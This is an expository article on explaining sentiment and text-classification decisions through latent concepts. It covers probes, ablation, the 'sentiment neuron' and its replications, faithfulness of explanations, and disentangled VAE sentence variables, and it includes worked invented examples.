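# Explaining sentiment and text-classification decisions in language models by latent concepts

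## What a latent-concept explanation claims, and how the claim can be tested

Sentiment classification is the task of deciding whether a text, such as a film review, expresses a favourable or an unfavourable opinion. It is a form of text classification, in which a program gives each text one label from a fixed list. Many current classifiers are neural networks derived from language models. Training adjusts a network's millions or billions of numerical weights until it labels example texts correctly, so nobody writes its rules by hand. The network outputs a label and a score, but no reason for them. Researchers use latent-concept explanations to try to explain the decision in ordinary words. They split the network's internal numbers into parts, give each part a name such as "praise for acting" or "past tense", and present the named parts as what the decision was based on.

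The classifier first splits a review into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the vector at any depth is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. The vector for a token or a text at a given layer is called a hidden state, written h. A final step, the prediction head, converts the last hidden state into one score per label. With two labels, the classifier outputs "positive" if the positive score minus the negative score is above zero.

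Reading the numbers in h one at a time rarely helps. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that single units often respond to several unrelated things. An explanation therefore needs to use something other than the raw numbers, usually latent variables.

### Latent variables, built in or extracted afterwards

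A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes in the text but that one can infer from it or compute inside the model. In the older, statistical sense the designer of a model puts the variable there from the start. Kim, Wiseman and Rush (2018), in *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language*, write such a model as

p(x, z) = p(z) p(x | z),

where x is the text and z the latent variable. In their simplest example the model draws z from K possible values, then draws every word of the text from a word distribution that belongs to that value. Bayes's rule runs the process backwards, from text to variable: p(z | x) = p(z) p(x | z) / p(x). Suppose there are two equally likely values, and "dull" makes up four words in a thousand under the first and one in a thousand under the second. A text consisting only of "dull" then comes from the first value with probability 0.8. With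 K values the denominator is a sum of K terms. If z is a continuous vector the sum becomes an integral, which deep models can usually only approximate.

These equations do not tie z to sentiment. The values of z sort texts into clusters, which someone has to read and name. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, cite a result that learning without labels cannot yield meaningful variables unless the designer builds in suitable assumptions.

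The newer sense starts from a finished classifier and leaves it as it is. The researcher looks for a set of fixed vectors d₁, d₂, …, dₘ, called directions, such that every hidden state is roughly a weighted sum of them:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

The directions are the same for all texts. The latent variables are the weights zⱼ, also called activations, which differ from text to text. A direction becomes a latent concept once a person gives it a meaning, such as "praise for acting". Some methods find directions from labelled examples with and without the concept. Others, such as sparse autoencoders (networks that learn a large set of directions and use only a few for each text), find them without labels, and people name them afterwards. Yeh and colleagues note that a model with built-in latent variables need not assume that concepts are directions, but its variables cannot explain a classifier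 that somebody else has already trained.

Barez and colleagues treat the formula as an approximation that holds in some settings. They list evidence that many concepts behave like directions, along with counterexamples in which a model spreads information over several interacting dimensions or encodes it nonlinearly. Directions can also overlap. If a model stores more concepts than its hidden state has dimensions, as many researchers suspect, the directions cannot all be at right angles. Suppose the praise and complaint directions each have length one and their dot product is 0.3. The projection of h on the praise direction is then z₁ + 0.3z₂, where z₁ is the praise activation and z₂ is the complaint activation. A review with no praise and a complaint activation of 2.0 would still score 0.6 on the praise direction.

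### Four questions

The sentence "this review is positive because it praises the acting" contains several claims, and any of them can be false while the others are true.

1. Does the variable match the named concept? A "praise for acting" variable should be high for reviews that praise the acting and low for the rest, including those that praise the music.
2. Does the model use it? Changing the variable should change the output.
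3. How much of the decision do the named variables cover? Something without a name may be doing most of the work.
4. Does the explanation help a person, for instance to predict what the classifier will do with the next review?

Published evaluation schemes use similar criteria. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) tests concepts for completeness, causality and interpretability. Barez and colleagues use five criteria, including stability, meaning whether a second run of the same method finds the same variables.

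### What a probe can show

The standard tool for the first question is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's hidden states. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the example of a frozen sentiment model whose hidden states are fed to a second classifier, which predicts each word's part of speech. If the probe does well on new texts, the property can be read from the hidden states.

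Even that modest conclusion needs a control, because the probe itself learns. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019) describes an early cautionary result in which probes could recover parts of speech quite accurately from networks with random, untrained weights. The hidden states of those networks still carried the identity of nearby words, and the probe could learn to map those words to parts of speech.

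In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how well probes can memorise a task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn from the same 45 tags as the real part-of-speech task. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. On hidden states from ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one extra layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The extra layer mostly helped the probe memorise, so its accuracy on the real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Belinkov adds that the control suits properties of single words and that its extension to whole sentences is unclear. This matters for sentiment because praise and complaint are usually properties of phrases or sentences.

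Even if a probe passes every control, the property it detects may play no part in the decision. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in the past tense. Tense could not help with that task because it never varied. A probe could still predict tense from the hidden states of one such network with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, compared with 82.9% for the same network trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Much of the information came from the pre-trained word vectors. In a related experiment, starting from random vectors cut the accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%.

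A poor probe score does not prove that information is irrelevant to a model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. At middle layers, swapping the parts of the hidden state that belong to the objects between images flipped predictions, even though probes recovered little about the count. At the last layer, a probe could read the count from those parts, but swapping them no longer affected the answer.

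### What removal adds

The second question calls for an intervention. Ablation removes a component or direction from the hidden state and lets the rest of the network run on what remains. For a single direction w the operation is

h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w,

which leaves h′ with a projection of zero on w and everything at right angles to w untouched. One can then count how many labels change, the label-flip rate, or record how far the scores move. A softer version appears in *NeuroFaith* (2025), which subtracts a chosen fraction of a concept's vector from the hidden state while the model classifies.

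In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used ablation to test whether BERT, an early transformer, uses the information that probes detect in it. They trained a probe, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe did better than guessing. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. Its accuracy before any removal was 94.0%, which is high because the input included the word it was predicting. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer, yet removing that information left BERT's accuracy almost unchanged at 94.2%. Removing information about fine-grained parts of speech reduced it to 12.3%. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much removing the property changed BERT's accuracy.

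Part of the drop to 12.3% had nothing to do with grammar, because the procedure deleted 585 directions, and deleting 585 random directions was enough to lower accuracy to 56.5%. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, and this time random deletion did more damage than deleting the part-of-speech directions, leaving accuracy at 4.9% compared with 14.6%. They then removed only one direction per tag, 45 in all, computed from the average hidden state of each tag. Accuracy fell to 65.4%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 93.9%. So BERT does use parts of speech, but the effect is about a third of the size that the first experiment suggested. In a further control, they gave the correct tags back to the damaged model, and accuracy returned to about 97%.

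Ablation can also miss information that the model uses. Barez and colleagues point out that the output may stay the same because a second copy of the information elsewhere in the network can take over. Patching is a useful complement. It replaces part of one text's hidden state with the same part from another text to test whether the output shifts toward the other text's output.

Even in newer models, a concept can be readable from the hidden state but have little effect on the output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a word's broader category is readable from the hidden state and whether the corresponding direction controls the model's word predictions. The categories were linearly readable in all four models tested, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions often had only weak control.

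### One review, worked through

An invented review makes the difference between the questions concrete. Suppose the named concepts have these activations: 2.0 for praise for acting, 1.5 for complaint about the plot and 0.5 for past tense. One unit of praise changes the positive-minus-negative score by +0.9, one unit of complaint by −0.8, and one unit of past tense by nothing. The prediction head also adds a constant of −0.1. The score is

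(2.0 × 0.9) + (1.5 × −0.8) + (0.5 × 0) − 0.1 = 1.8 − 1.2 + 0 − 0.1 = +0.5,

and the label is "positive". Without the praise the score would be −1.3 and the label would flip. Without the past tense nothing changes. A probe would find the past tense all the same, because it really is in the hidden state, and an explanation that listed it among the reasons would be wrong.

If the praise activation drops to 1.0 and an unnamed part of the hidden state adds +0.9, the total is again +0.5.

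| Term | Contribution, first case | Score without it | Contribution, second case | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for acting | +1.8 | −1.3 | +0.9 | −0.4 |
| Complaint about plot | −1.2 | +1.7 | −1.2 | +1.7 |
| Past tense | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Constant | −0.1 | | −0.1 | |
| Unnamed remainder | 0 | | +0.9 | −0.4 |
| Total | +0.5 | | +0.5 | |

In the second case the named concepts and the constant add up to −0.4, which means "negative", so they no longer explain the label. But removing the praise still flips the label, so an ablation test would show the praise as decisive in both cases, and only the third question distinguishes the two cases.

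The invented head is a weighted sum plus a constant. For heads of this kind, *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) proves that the concept contributions and the constant add up exactly to the score that the network computes from the rebuilt hidden state, z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ. The score from the real hidden state can differ. The paper shows that the typical gap between the two scores is at most the typical reconstruction error multiplied by the largest factor by which the head can magnify a change in its input. The actual gap may be much smaller. A large reconstruction error is harmless if it doesn't affect the head's output, but even a small error can reverse a decision with a margin of only 0.5.

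Studies of classifiers therefore commonly count labels instead. Recovery accuracy, the measure in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, is the share of texts that keep their label when the rebuilt hidden state replaces the original. It is more relevant than reconstruction error, since later layers discard much of what a hidden state contains, but it is coarse. In the invented example, if the praise activation were 1.5 and the remainder +0.45, the named part of the score would be only +0.05. The label would stay the same after rebuilding, even though nine tenths of the margin came from the unnamed remainder.

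Yeh and colleagues describe another measure, the completeness score. To compute it, they train a new mapping from the concept scores back into the network and compare the resulting accuracy with the original model's, after subtracting chance accuracy from both. The score measures whether the concepts hold enough information for the task, but not whether the network's own later layers use that information in the same way. One of their examples shows that the score need not rise gradually as concepts are added. If the label depends on whether an odd number of m coin tosses came up heads, using all m tosses as concepts gives a score of 1, and using any m − 1 of them gives 0.

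### One decision, or the classifier in general

The table explains a single decision, which is often called a local explanation. Alishahi and colleagues distinguish this from a global explanation, which describes what a model has learned in general. Concept methods provide both, and people can easily mistake a global result for the reason a model chose a particular label.

Yeh and colleagues define the TCAV score (from "testing with concept activation vectors") as a global measure, the share of training examples in a class whose score for that class rises when the hidden state is shifted slightly in the concept's direction. In the invented classifier, a shift towards praise raises the positive score for every review, including positive reviews that never mention the acting, so praise gets a TCAV score of 100% for the class "positive". Complaint and past tense both get 0% for "positive", although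 complaint lowers the positive score and past tense has no effect on it. Their TCAV scores differ only for "negative". The TCAV score also does not distinguish a concept that drives the output from one that merely correlates with it in the data. Comparing pairs of texts that differ in one concept is a more direct check, where such pairs exist.

### Faithful, plausible and useful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of an explanation that readers easily confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing people find it. "Positive, because of the praise for acting" is equally plausible in both versions of the invented review but much less faithful in the second. Where the stakes are high, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.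 Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation reflects the model's real reasoning.

They therefore argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. Checking explanations against the correct labels does not help either, because wrong predictions also have causes to explain.

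An explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected how the model reached its output. The fourth question, whether an explanation is useful, therefore needs its own experiment. In the simplest version, described by Barez and colleagues, people predict the model's output on new texts with and without the explanation, and the two success rates are compared. The difference measures simulatability, and a gain does not establish faithfulness.

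Jacovi and Goldberg also think we shouldn't demand perfect faithfulness. An explanation simplifies, so it will always fail on some input. They would rather assess how faithful an explanation is for a particular task, a group of similar inputs or even a single input. The invented classifier shows why assessing single inputs matters, because the same three named concepts account for the whole score of one review but give the wrong label for the other.

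## The sentiment neuron: one unit that predicts sentiment but is not needed

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) reported the best-known latent concept for sentiment in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a language model on 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels, and found that the value of one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable.

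The model was a multiplicative LSTM, a type of recurrent network. A recurrent network reads a text in order and rewrites its hidden state after every step. Here each step was one byte, roughly one character, and the training task was to predict the next byte. The hidden state had 4,096 entries, usually called units or neurons. To build a sentiment classifier, Radford and his co-authors ran each labelled review through the finished model, took the hidden state after the last byte, squeezed every entry into the range from −1 to 1, and trained a logistic regression on the result. Such a classifier gives each unit value uⱼ a weight wⱼ and outputs "positive" when

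w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆u₄₀₉₆ + b > 0,

where b is a constant.

They trained the weights with an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of |w₁| + … + |w₄₀₉₆| to the training error and drives the weights of unhelpful units to exactly zero. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews, the classifier reached 91.8%, compared with 90.2% for the previous best system, a combination of 30 models. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), which announced the work, reports that the penalised classifier used surprisingly few units, and that a closer look revealed one that predicts sentiment.

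On IMDB, a collection of full-length film reviews, the final values of this unit formed two humps, one for negative and one for positive reviews. A threshold between them classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly. Using all 4,096 units raised this to 92.88%. Radford and colleagues inferred from the 0.58-point gap that the unit held "almost all information the model retains that is relevant to sentiment analysis".

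Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit at +1 or −1 at every step while the model generated new reviews. The model produced praise for a hammock and a pair of trousers at +1 and complaints about wasted money at −1, although one of the −1 samples opened by calling the product a "great little item". They suggest that such lapses may reflect the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star as one-star reviews. The experiment is good evidence that the unit influences the words the language model generates, but it doesn't test the classifier, which they trained separately on top of the model.

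They left open why a single unit came to represent sentiment. Knowing the tone of a review helps predict its next words, and the gates of an LSTM act on each unit separately, which may encourage concepts to line up with single units. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found only weak alignment of this kind in 12 newer language models. Single units matched human ratings of words, such as their pleasantness, slightly better on average than randomly chosen axes, but much worse than the best axes available. Research on transformers now mostly looks for sentiment directions rather than single units.

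### Deleting the unit

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested the claim that almost all the sentiment information was in one unit. Using the language model's published weights, they trained new logistic regressions on three sets of features: all the units, all except the sentiment unit, and the sentiment unit alone. They used SST, IMDB, short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes (MR) and customer product reviews (CR). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

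| Units given to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All but the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment unit alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Deleting the unit never lowered accuracy by more than 0.66 points. On SST, accuracy rose, though by too little to show that the unit reduces accuracy. The bottom row also weakens the original inference. On IMDB, the dataset behind the "almost all" claim, the unit alone came within a point of the full set, but on the three collections of short texts it was about three points less accurate. On SST, its error rate was 11.5%, compared with 8.2% for the full set.

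Other units evidently carry sentiment information too. When Donnelly and Roegiest trained a classifier on each unit in turn, some performed comparably to the sentiment unit. They then drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units and trained a classifier on each set. These classifiers usually beat the sentiment unit on SST. Their accuracies were roughly normally distributed, and the sentiment unit's accuracy fell in the lower tail. A random set has only about a 2.4% chance (100/4,096) of including the sentiment unit, which is too small to explain the result. The comparison favors the random sets because each has 100 units, and the sentiment unit is still a remarkably good predictor for a single unit.

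Donnelly and Roegiest also retrained the classifier 4,096 times, leaving out a different unit each time. The best of these classifiers reached 92.15% on SST, and the unit it left out was barely better than chance on its own. They took this as a sign that some units lower accuracy. But with thousands of attempts, a few classifiers should beat the one with all the units by luck, and removing several of the supposedly harmful units together did not substantially improve accuracy.

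This kind of training seems to produce the unit regularly. Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the language model from scratch and again found a single strongly predictive unit. Its sign was reversed, as in an earlier reproduction by NVIDIA, so researchers need to check the unit against labelled reviews to learn which sentiment a positive value indicates.

### Why a sufficient unit can be unnecessary

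A unit is sufficient to predict sentiment if a classifier can do well using only that unit, and necessary if a classifier cannot do well without it. A unit can be sufficient but not necessary when the same information also exists elsewhere in the model.

Take two invented units, a and b, which both equal +1 for every positive review and −1 for every negative one. Either is sufficient, and neither is necessary. Now suppose a classifier computes

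0.9a + 0.1b − 0.2.

The classifier scores positive reviews +0.8 and negative ones −1.2, so it labels them all correctly. If we set a to zero and leave the weights alone, positive reviews score 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 and the classifier mislabels them all. If we instead delete a and train a new classifier, it learns to use b and makes no mistakes. So the original classifier relied on a, but the hidden state still contains the sentiment information without it.

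The L1 penalty can hide this kind of redundancy. If a and b are equally good, the penalty is the same whether the weight is split between them or all given to one. If a is slightly stronger, the penalty is smallest when a gets all the weight. The units on the short list that first drew attention to the sentiment neuron are therefore enough for the task, but a unit with a weight of zero may still carry a lot of information about sentiment.

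Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the classifier after every deletion. Their results show that plenty of sentiment information remains in the other 4,095 units, which refutes the stronger claim of Radford and colleagues. The plotted weights of the first classifier suggest that it did use the sentiment unit, because the unit's weight stands out clearly from the rest, and the retraining results do not show otherwise.

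Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, studied the same choice in image classification, with pixels instead of hidden units. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with an average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on normal images fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained from scratch on the degraded images reached 63.53%. Much of the first drop therefore came from inputs unlike any the network had seen in training. Retraining removes that problem, but it tests a different network from the one that needed explaining. And if accuracy holds up after retraining, the deleted part may have been useless, or other parts may carry the same information.

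### Redundancy without retraining

Ablation with fixed weights can miss a unit's contribution too. Suppose the invented classifier splits its weight evenly, 0.5a + 0.5b − 0.2. Setting a to zero gives positive reviews a score of +0.3 and negative ones −0.7, so no label changes even though a had half the weight. An L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights, favours this even split over putting all the weight on one unit, since 0.5² + 0.5² is less than 1².

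*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (Blicharz and Grunwald, 2026) reports a real case in a different classification task, telling AI-written from human-written text. The researchers collected 9,216 hidden-state values from BERT for each text and used an L1 penalty to select fewer than 1% of them. Classifiers trained on only these values were right for 86.5% to 97.2% of texts, depending on which of six AI systems had written the machine texts. But when the researchers replaced the selected values with their averages in the input to a fixed, L2-penalised classifier that read all 9,216, its accuracy fell by at most 0.11 percentage points for five of the six systems and by 1.06 points for the sixth.

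Redundancy also occurs inside language models, without a separate classifier. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that make words beginning with a vowel more likely after "an". They silenced almost all other neurons of the same type in the six layers concerned and tested every combination of the six. They measured damage by the KL divergence between the model's normal and altered predictions, which is zero when the two are identical. The divergence was 4.56 with none of the six active, 0.68 with only the strongest, and 0.06 with all six. Removing the strongest and keeping the other five left it between 0.06 and 0.07. The researchers call this redundant voting. Not every group has this redundancy. In one that copies words from earlier in the text, removing one neuron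 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) also discuss the sentiment neuron in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. To test whether a network relies on single units or on patterns across many, they propose comparing the effect of silencing single units with the effect of removing a direction spread over many units. In the invented example, removing the direction in which a and b rise together would erase both copies at once. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) recommends the same comparison, after finding that removing single, clearly readable units hardly changed a model's next-word predictions.

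Deletion also cannot show whether a model had to develop such a unit, because, as Leavitt and Morcos point out, the other units learned their roles while the deleted one was present. Testing this requires training a network while discouraging it from forming selective units. Leavitt and Morcos did this in separate work and found such units largely unnecessary.

### The end of the review counts most

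The classifiers described so far use the hidden state after the last byte. Radford and colleagues called the sentiment unit an estimate of local sentiment and suspected that the model concentrates on the last few sentences of a long document. Donnelly and Roegiest tested for this weakness by adding "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to the end of test reviews. They compared the final hidden state with the average of the hidden states over the whole text, using all the units in both cases.

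| Test texts | Accuracy, final state (%) | Accuracy, averaged states (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SST, unchanged | 91.76 | 88.03 |
| SST with "Wonderful" added | 52.17 | 89.13 |
| SST with "Terrible" added | 72.16 | 89.02 |
| IMDB, unchanged | 92.28 | 92.82 |
| IMDB with one positive word added | 91.16 | 92.87 |
| IMDB with ten positive words added | 50.30 | 89.73 |

Adding one positive word reduced the final-state classifier to little better than guessing on SST. IMDB reviews are about ten times as long, and adding ten words had a similar effect there. The averaged states were more robust because a single word contributes only a small share of the average, but they are less accurate on short reviews. A classifier that combined both kinds of features was the most accurate on unchanged IMDB reviews, at 93.86%, but its accuracy fell to 53.93% on SST with "Wonderful" added.

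### Reading the unit for one review

Suppose a review praises the acting but complains about the plot, and the sentiment unit's value is −0.7 at the end of the review. If the classifier is a threshold on that unit, this value fully determines the decision. But it explains almost nothing, because "negative, since the sentiment is negative" only restates the label. A reader would want to know whether the plot outweighed the acting, which the final value doesn't show.

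The unit's value after each character can suggest which words the model responded to. OpenAI shows it shifting sharply at words like "best" and "horrendous". But the position of a shift can mislead. In a sentence ending "got lost in the film", the value fell after "lost" and fell further at the end, although "in the film" expresses no opinion.

If the classifier uses all 4,096 units, the sentiment unit contributes its weight times its value. Whether that contribution decides the label for this review depends on the sum of the other units' contributions. The accuracies of 91.76% and 91.87% don't show whether it does, because two classifiers can make the same number of mistakes on different reviews.

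The unit's value may not match the sentiment of some reviews. Donnelly and Roegiest found that 30% to 40% of the misclassified texts were the same whether they used final or averaged states. Many of those they inspected expressed their opinion indirectly, such as one that likened a film to Orwell, Kafka and George Lucas thrown into a blender.

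## Latent variables built into the model: grammatical roles and text classes

Researchers can build latent variables into a model before training, rather than finding them in a network that wasn't designed to contain them, as happened with the sentiment unit. They can structure the model so that each variable is likely to represent something a person can name. Researchers have tried this with grammatical roles, such as subject and verb, and with groups of similar texts.

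### How a sentence autoencoder works

An autoencoder compresses its input into a short code and rebuilds the input from that code. A variational autoencoder (VAE) does this with probabilities. Felhi (2023), in *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention*, explains how it handles a sentence x:

1. The encoder, a neural network, reads the sentence and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each entry of a latent vector z. These define a distribution, q(z | x).
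2. The model draws z from this distribution. For each entry it takes a random number ε from a standard normal distribution and computes μ + σε.
3. The decoder, a second network, goes through the sentence word by word and gives each word a probability based on z and the words before it. The product of these probabilities is p(x | z).
4. Training adjusts both networks so that the original sentence becomes more probable, while q(z | x) stays close to a fixed starting distribution p(z), usually a standard normal with independent entries.

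Since deep models usually cannot compute p(x) exactly when z is continuous, the VAE maximises a lower bound on log p(x):

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL[q(z | x) ‖ p(z)],

where E is the average over values of z drawn from q(z | x). The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the starting one. For a single entry it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), so an entry with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 costs 0.82. An entry with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 costs nothing, but if it has those values for every sentence it carries no information. The gap between the two sides of the bound is the divergence between q(z | x) and the exact distribution that Bayes's rule would give.

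*Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015) introduced this kind of model for sentences. It showed that moving in small steps from one sentence's z to another's produces intermediate sentences that change gradually. It also reported a problem called posterior collapse. A decoder can often predict the next word well from the previous words alone. When it does, training drives the KL term to zero and z becomes useless. A common remedy is to multiply the KL term by a weight β that starts at zero and rises slowly.

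A latent vector z is disentangled if each part captures one factor of variation and no two parts capture the same factor. In a model disentangled by grammatical role, changing one part of z would replace the subject of the sentence and leave the verb and object unchanged.

### One variable per grammatical role

Felhi's attention-driven model, ADVAE, is based on machine translation models. When a translation model produces a word, a mechanism called attention assigns a weight to each word in the source sentence and gives the model the weighted average of the words' vectors. The weights often show which source words correspond to which translated ones. ADVAE "translates" a sentence into a fixed number of latent variables, usually four or eight, and then back into the same sentence.

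In the encoder, each latent variable has its own learned vector, which occupies the position a translated word would have. Attention gathers information for it from the words of the sentence, and the result determines the means and standard deviations of the latent variable, which is itself a small vector. The decoder attends to the latent variables as if they were the words of a source sentence as it generates text. Felhi trained the model on 90,000 short, regular English sentences from SNLI, a dataset for research on inference. The training data contained no grammatical labels.

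To find out what the variables had captured, Felhi used a separate parser to locate the verb, subject, direct object and prepositional object of each sentence. To measure a variable's influence in the decoder, he generated a sentence from a random z, redrew that variable, and generated again. Its influence on a role is the share of sentence pairs in which the words filling that role changed, counting only pairs in which both sentences have the role. In the encoder, its influence is the share of sentences in which its largest attention weight falls on a word in that role. The decoder measure is the stronger evidence, because a large attention weight shows where information could have come from but not what the variable stores.

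For each role, Felhi subtracted the second-highest influence from the highest. For example, if redrawing each of the four variables in turn changes the subject in 70%, 20%, 10% and 10% of pairs, the subject scores 0.5. The sum over the four roles, here called concentration, can reach 4. Because concentration would reach 4 even if a single variable controlled the whole sentence, Felhi also counted how many different variables had the highest influence on at least one role.

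The table compares ADVAE with two ordinary sentence autoencoders, one recurrent and one transformer-based, using the decoder measure and β = 0.4. It also includes the Yelp customer review dataset and Felhi's later model, QKVAE.

| Model | SNLI: concentration | SNLI: distinct variables | Yelp: concentration | Yelp: distinct variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent VAE | 0.91 | 1.40 | 0.49 | 1.80 |
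| Transformer VAE | 0.11 | 3.80 | 0.11 | 3.00 |
| ADVAE, four variables | 0.84 | 3.00 | 0.22 | 2.20 |
| QKVAE, four content variables | 1.31 | 3.00 | 0.87 | 2.40 |

On SNLI, the recurrent model concentrates each role well but often puts several roles into the same variable. The transformer VAE spreads the roles over different variables, but none of them has much specific influence. ADVAE does reasonably well at both concentrating and separating the roles, with one variable for verbs, one for subjects, and one for both kinds of object. Its encoder also follows the roles better than a simple rule based on each role's usual position in the sentence, with a concentration of 1.43 compared with 0.98.

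The comparison is slightly uneven because Felhi redrew a whole vector in ADVAE but only a single number in the ordinary autoencoders. He argues that this favours the ordinary models, because a single number is less able to encode several roles. But changing a single number may also alter less of the sentence, which would keep its concentration low. Even ADVAE's concentration of 0.84 is far from 4.

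### Changing the verb changes other words

Felhi's examples show why the scores are low. Resampling the verb variable turned "a man and woman are sitting on a couch" into "a man and woman are running on a grassy field". The new verb would have been odd with a couch, so the decoder changed the place as well. When Felhi took the object variable from a sentence about a man playing with his dog and put it into one about a woman talking on a train, the verb changed too, and the woman was "performing a trick".

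An earlier model had the same problem. In *Disentangling semantics in language through VAEs and a certain architectural choice*, Felhi, Le Roux and Seddah (2020) used 48 latent variables on three levels and found one that mostly controlled the verb. Resampling it changed a sentence about a girl holding a ball into one about a girl riding a bike down the sidewalk, which kept the subject but changed the object along with the verb. Swapping the variable between two sentences also changed other words unexpectedly, and they concluded that the model could not change verbs independently of their subjects.

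Felhi calls this co-adaptation and distinguishes it from entanglement. The latent vector may hold the verb and object separately, but the decoder has learned which verbs go with which objects and adjusts the sentence accordingly. The prior p(z) treats the variables as independent, but the words in a real sentence depend on each other. Felhi tried a layered version of ADVAE in which some latent variables depend on others. Some training runs did nearly as well as the standard model and others failed completely, so the average scores were lower.

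This limits what the variables can explain. To test whether a verb matters to a sentiment classifier, one would ideally compare two reviews that differ only in the verb. If the object also changes, either change could be the reason the label changed.

ADVAE's second weakness is that it depends on regular sentences. Yelp reviews are about as long as the SNLI sentences, but far fewer of them follow the subject–verb–object pattern. On Yelp, ADVAE's concentration drops to 0.22, less than half that of the recurrent VAE, while its count of distinct variables is only slightly higher. Felhi interprets the Yelp results as confirming the SNLI comparison by smaller margins, but the decoder scores barely support that. Part of the drop may be measurement noise, since his rules for finding the roles rely on the sentence being built around a verb.

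He also noticed that some ADVAE variables trained on Yelp controlled sentence structure, such as whether a sentence contained a list. QKVAE has a separate latent variable for structure, which helps set the decoder's attention weights, while the other variables encode content. With structure held fixed, resampling a content variable affects a more predictable part of the sentence, and concentration on Yelp rises to 0.87. The encoder scores do not improve. Felhi had expected this because a content variable may draw on the subject of one sentence and the object of another with a different structure.

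### Why texts alone cannot determine the variables

ADVAE needed a special design because the training bound does not favour variables that people would recognise. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a general version of this point in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any model with two or more independent latent variables z that have a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z. A model built on f(z) can therefore produce the same data with the same probabilities. A method that uses only the data cannot tell the two models apart, so the variables it finds must be entangled with respect to at least one of them.

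Rotation is the simplest case. Suppose a review depends on two independent standard normal variables, z₁ for opinion of the acting and z₂ for opinion of the plot. Define

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

Both new variables have variance 1 and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they too are independent standard normals. A decoder that receives u and v can recover z₁ = (u + v)/√2 and z₂ = (u − v)/√2 and produce the same reviews. But u represents overall opinion, and v represents preference for the acting over the plot. A review with z₁ = 2 and z₂ = −1 has u ≈ 0.7 and v ≈ 2.1. In terms of z₁ and z₂, the review is "loved the acting, disliked the plot"; in terms of u and v, it is "mildly favourable, much fonder of the acting than of the plot". Both descriptions are readable, and it is impossible to tell from the reviews, however many there are, which pair of variables is the real one.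 The theorem also covers distributions without this rotational symmetry, such as uniform ones.

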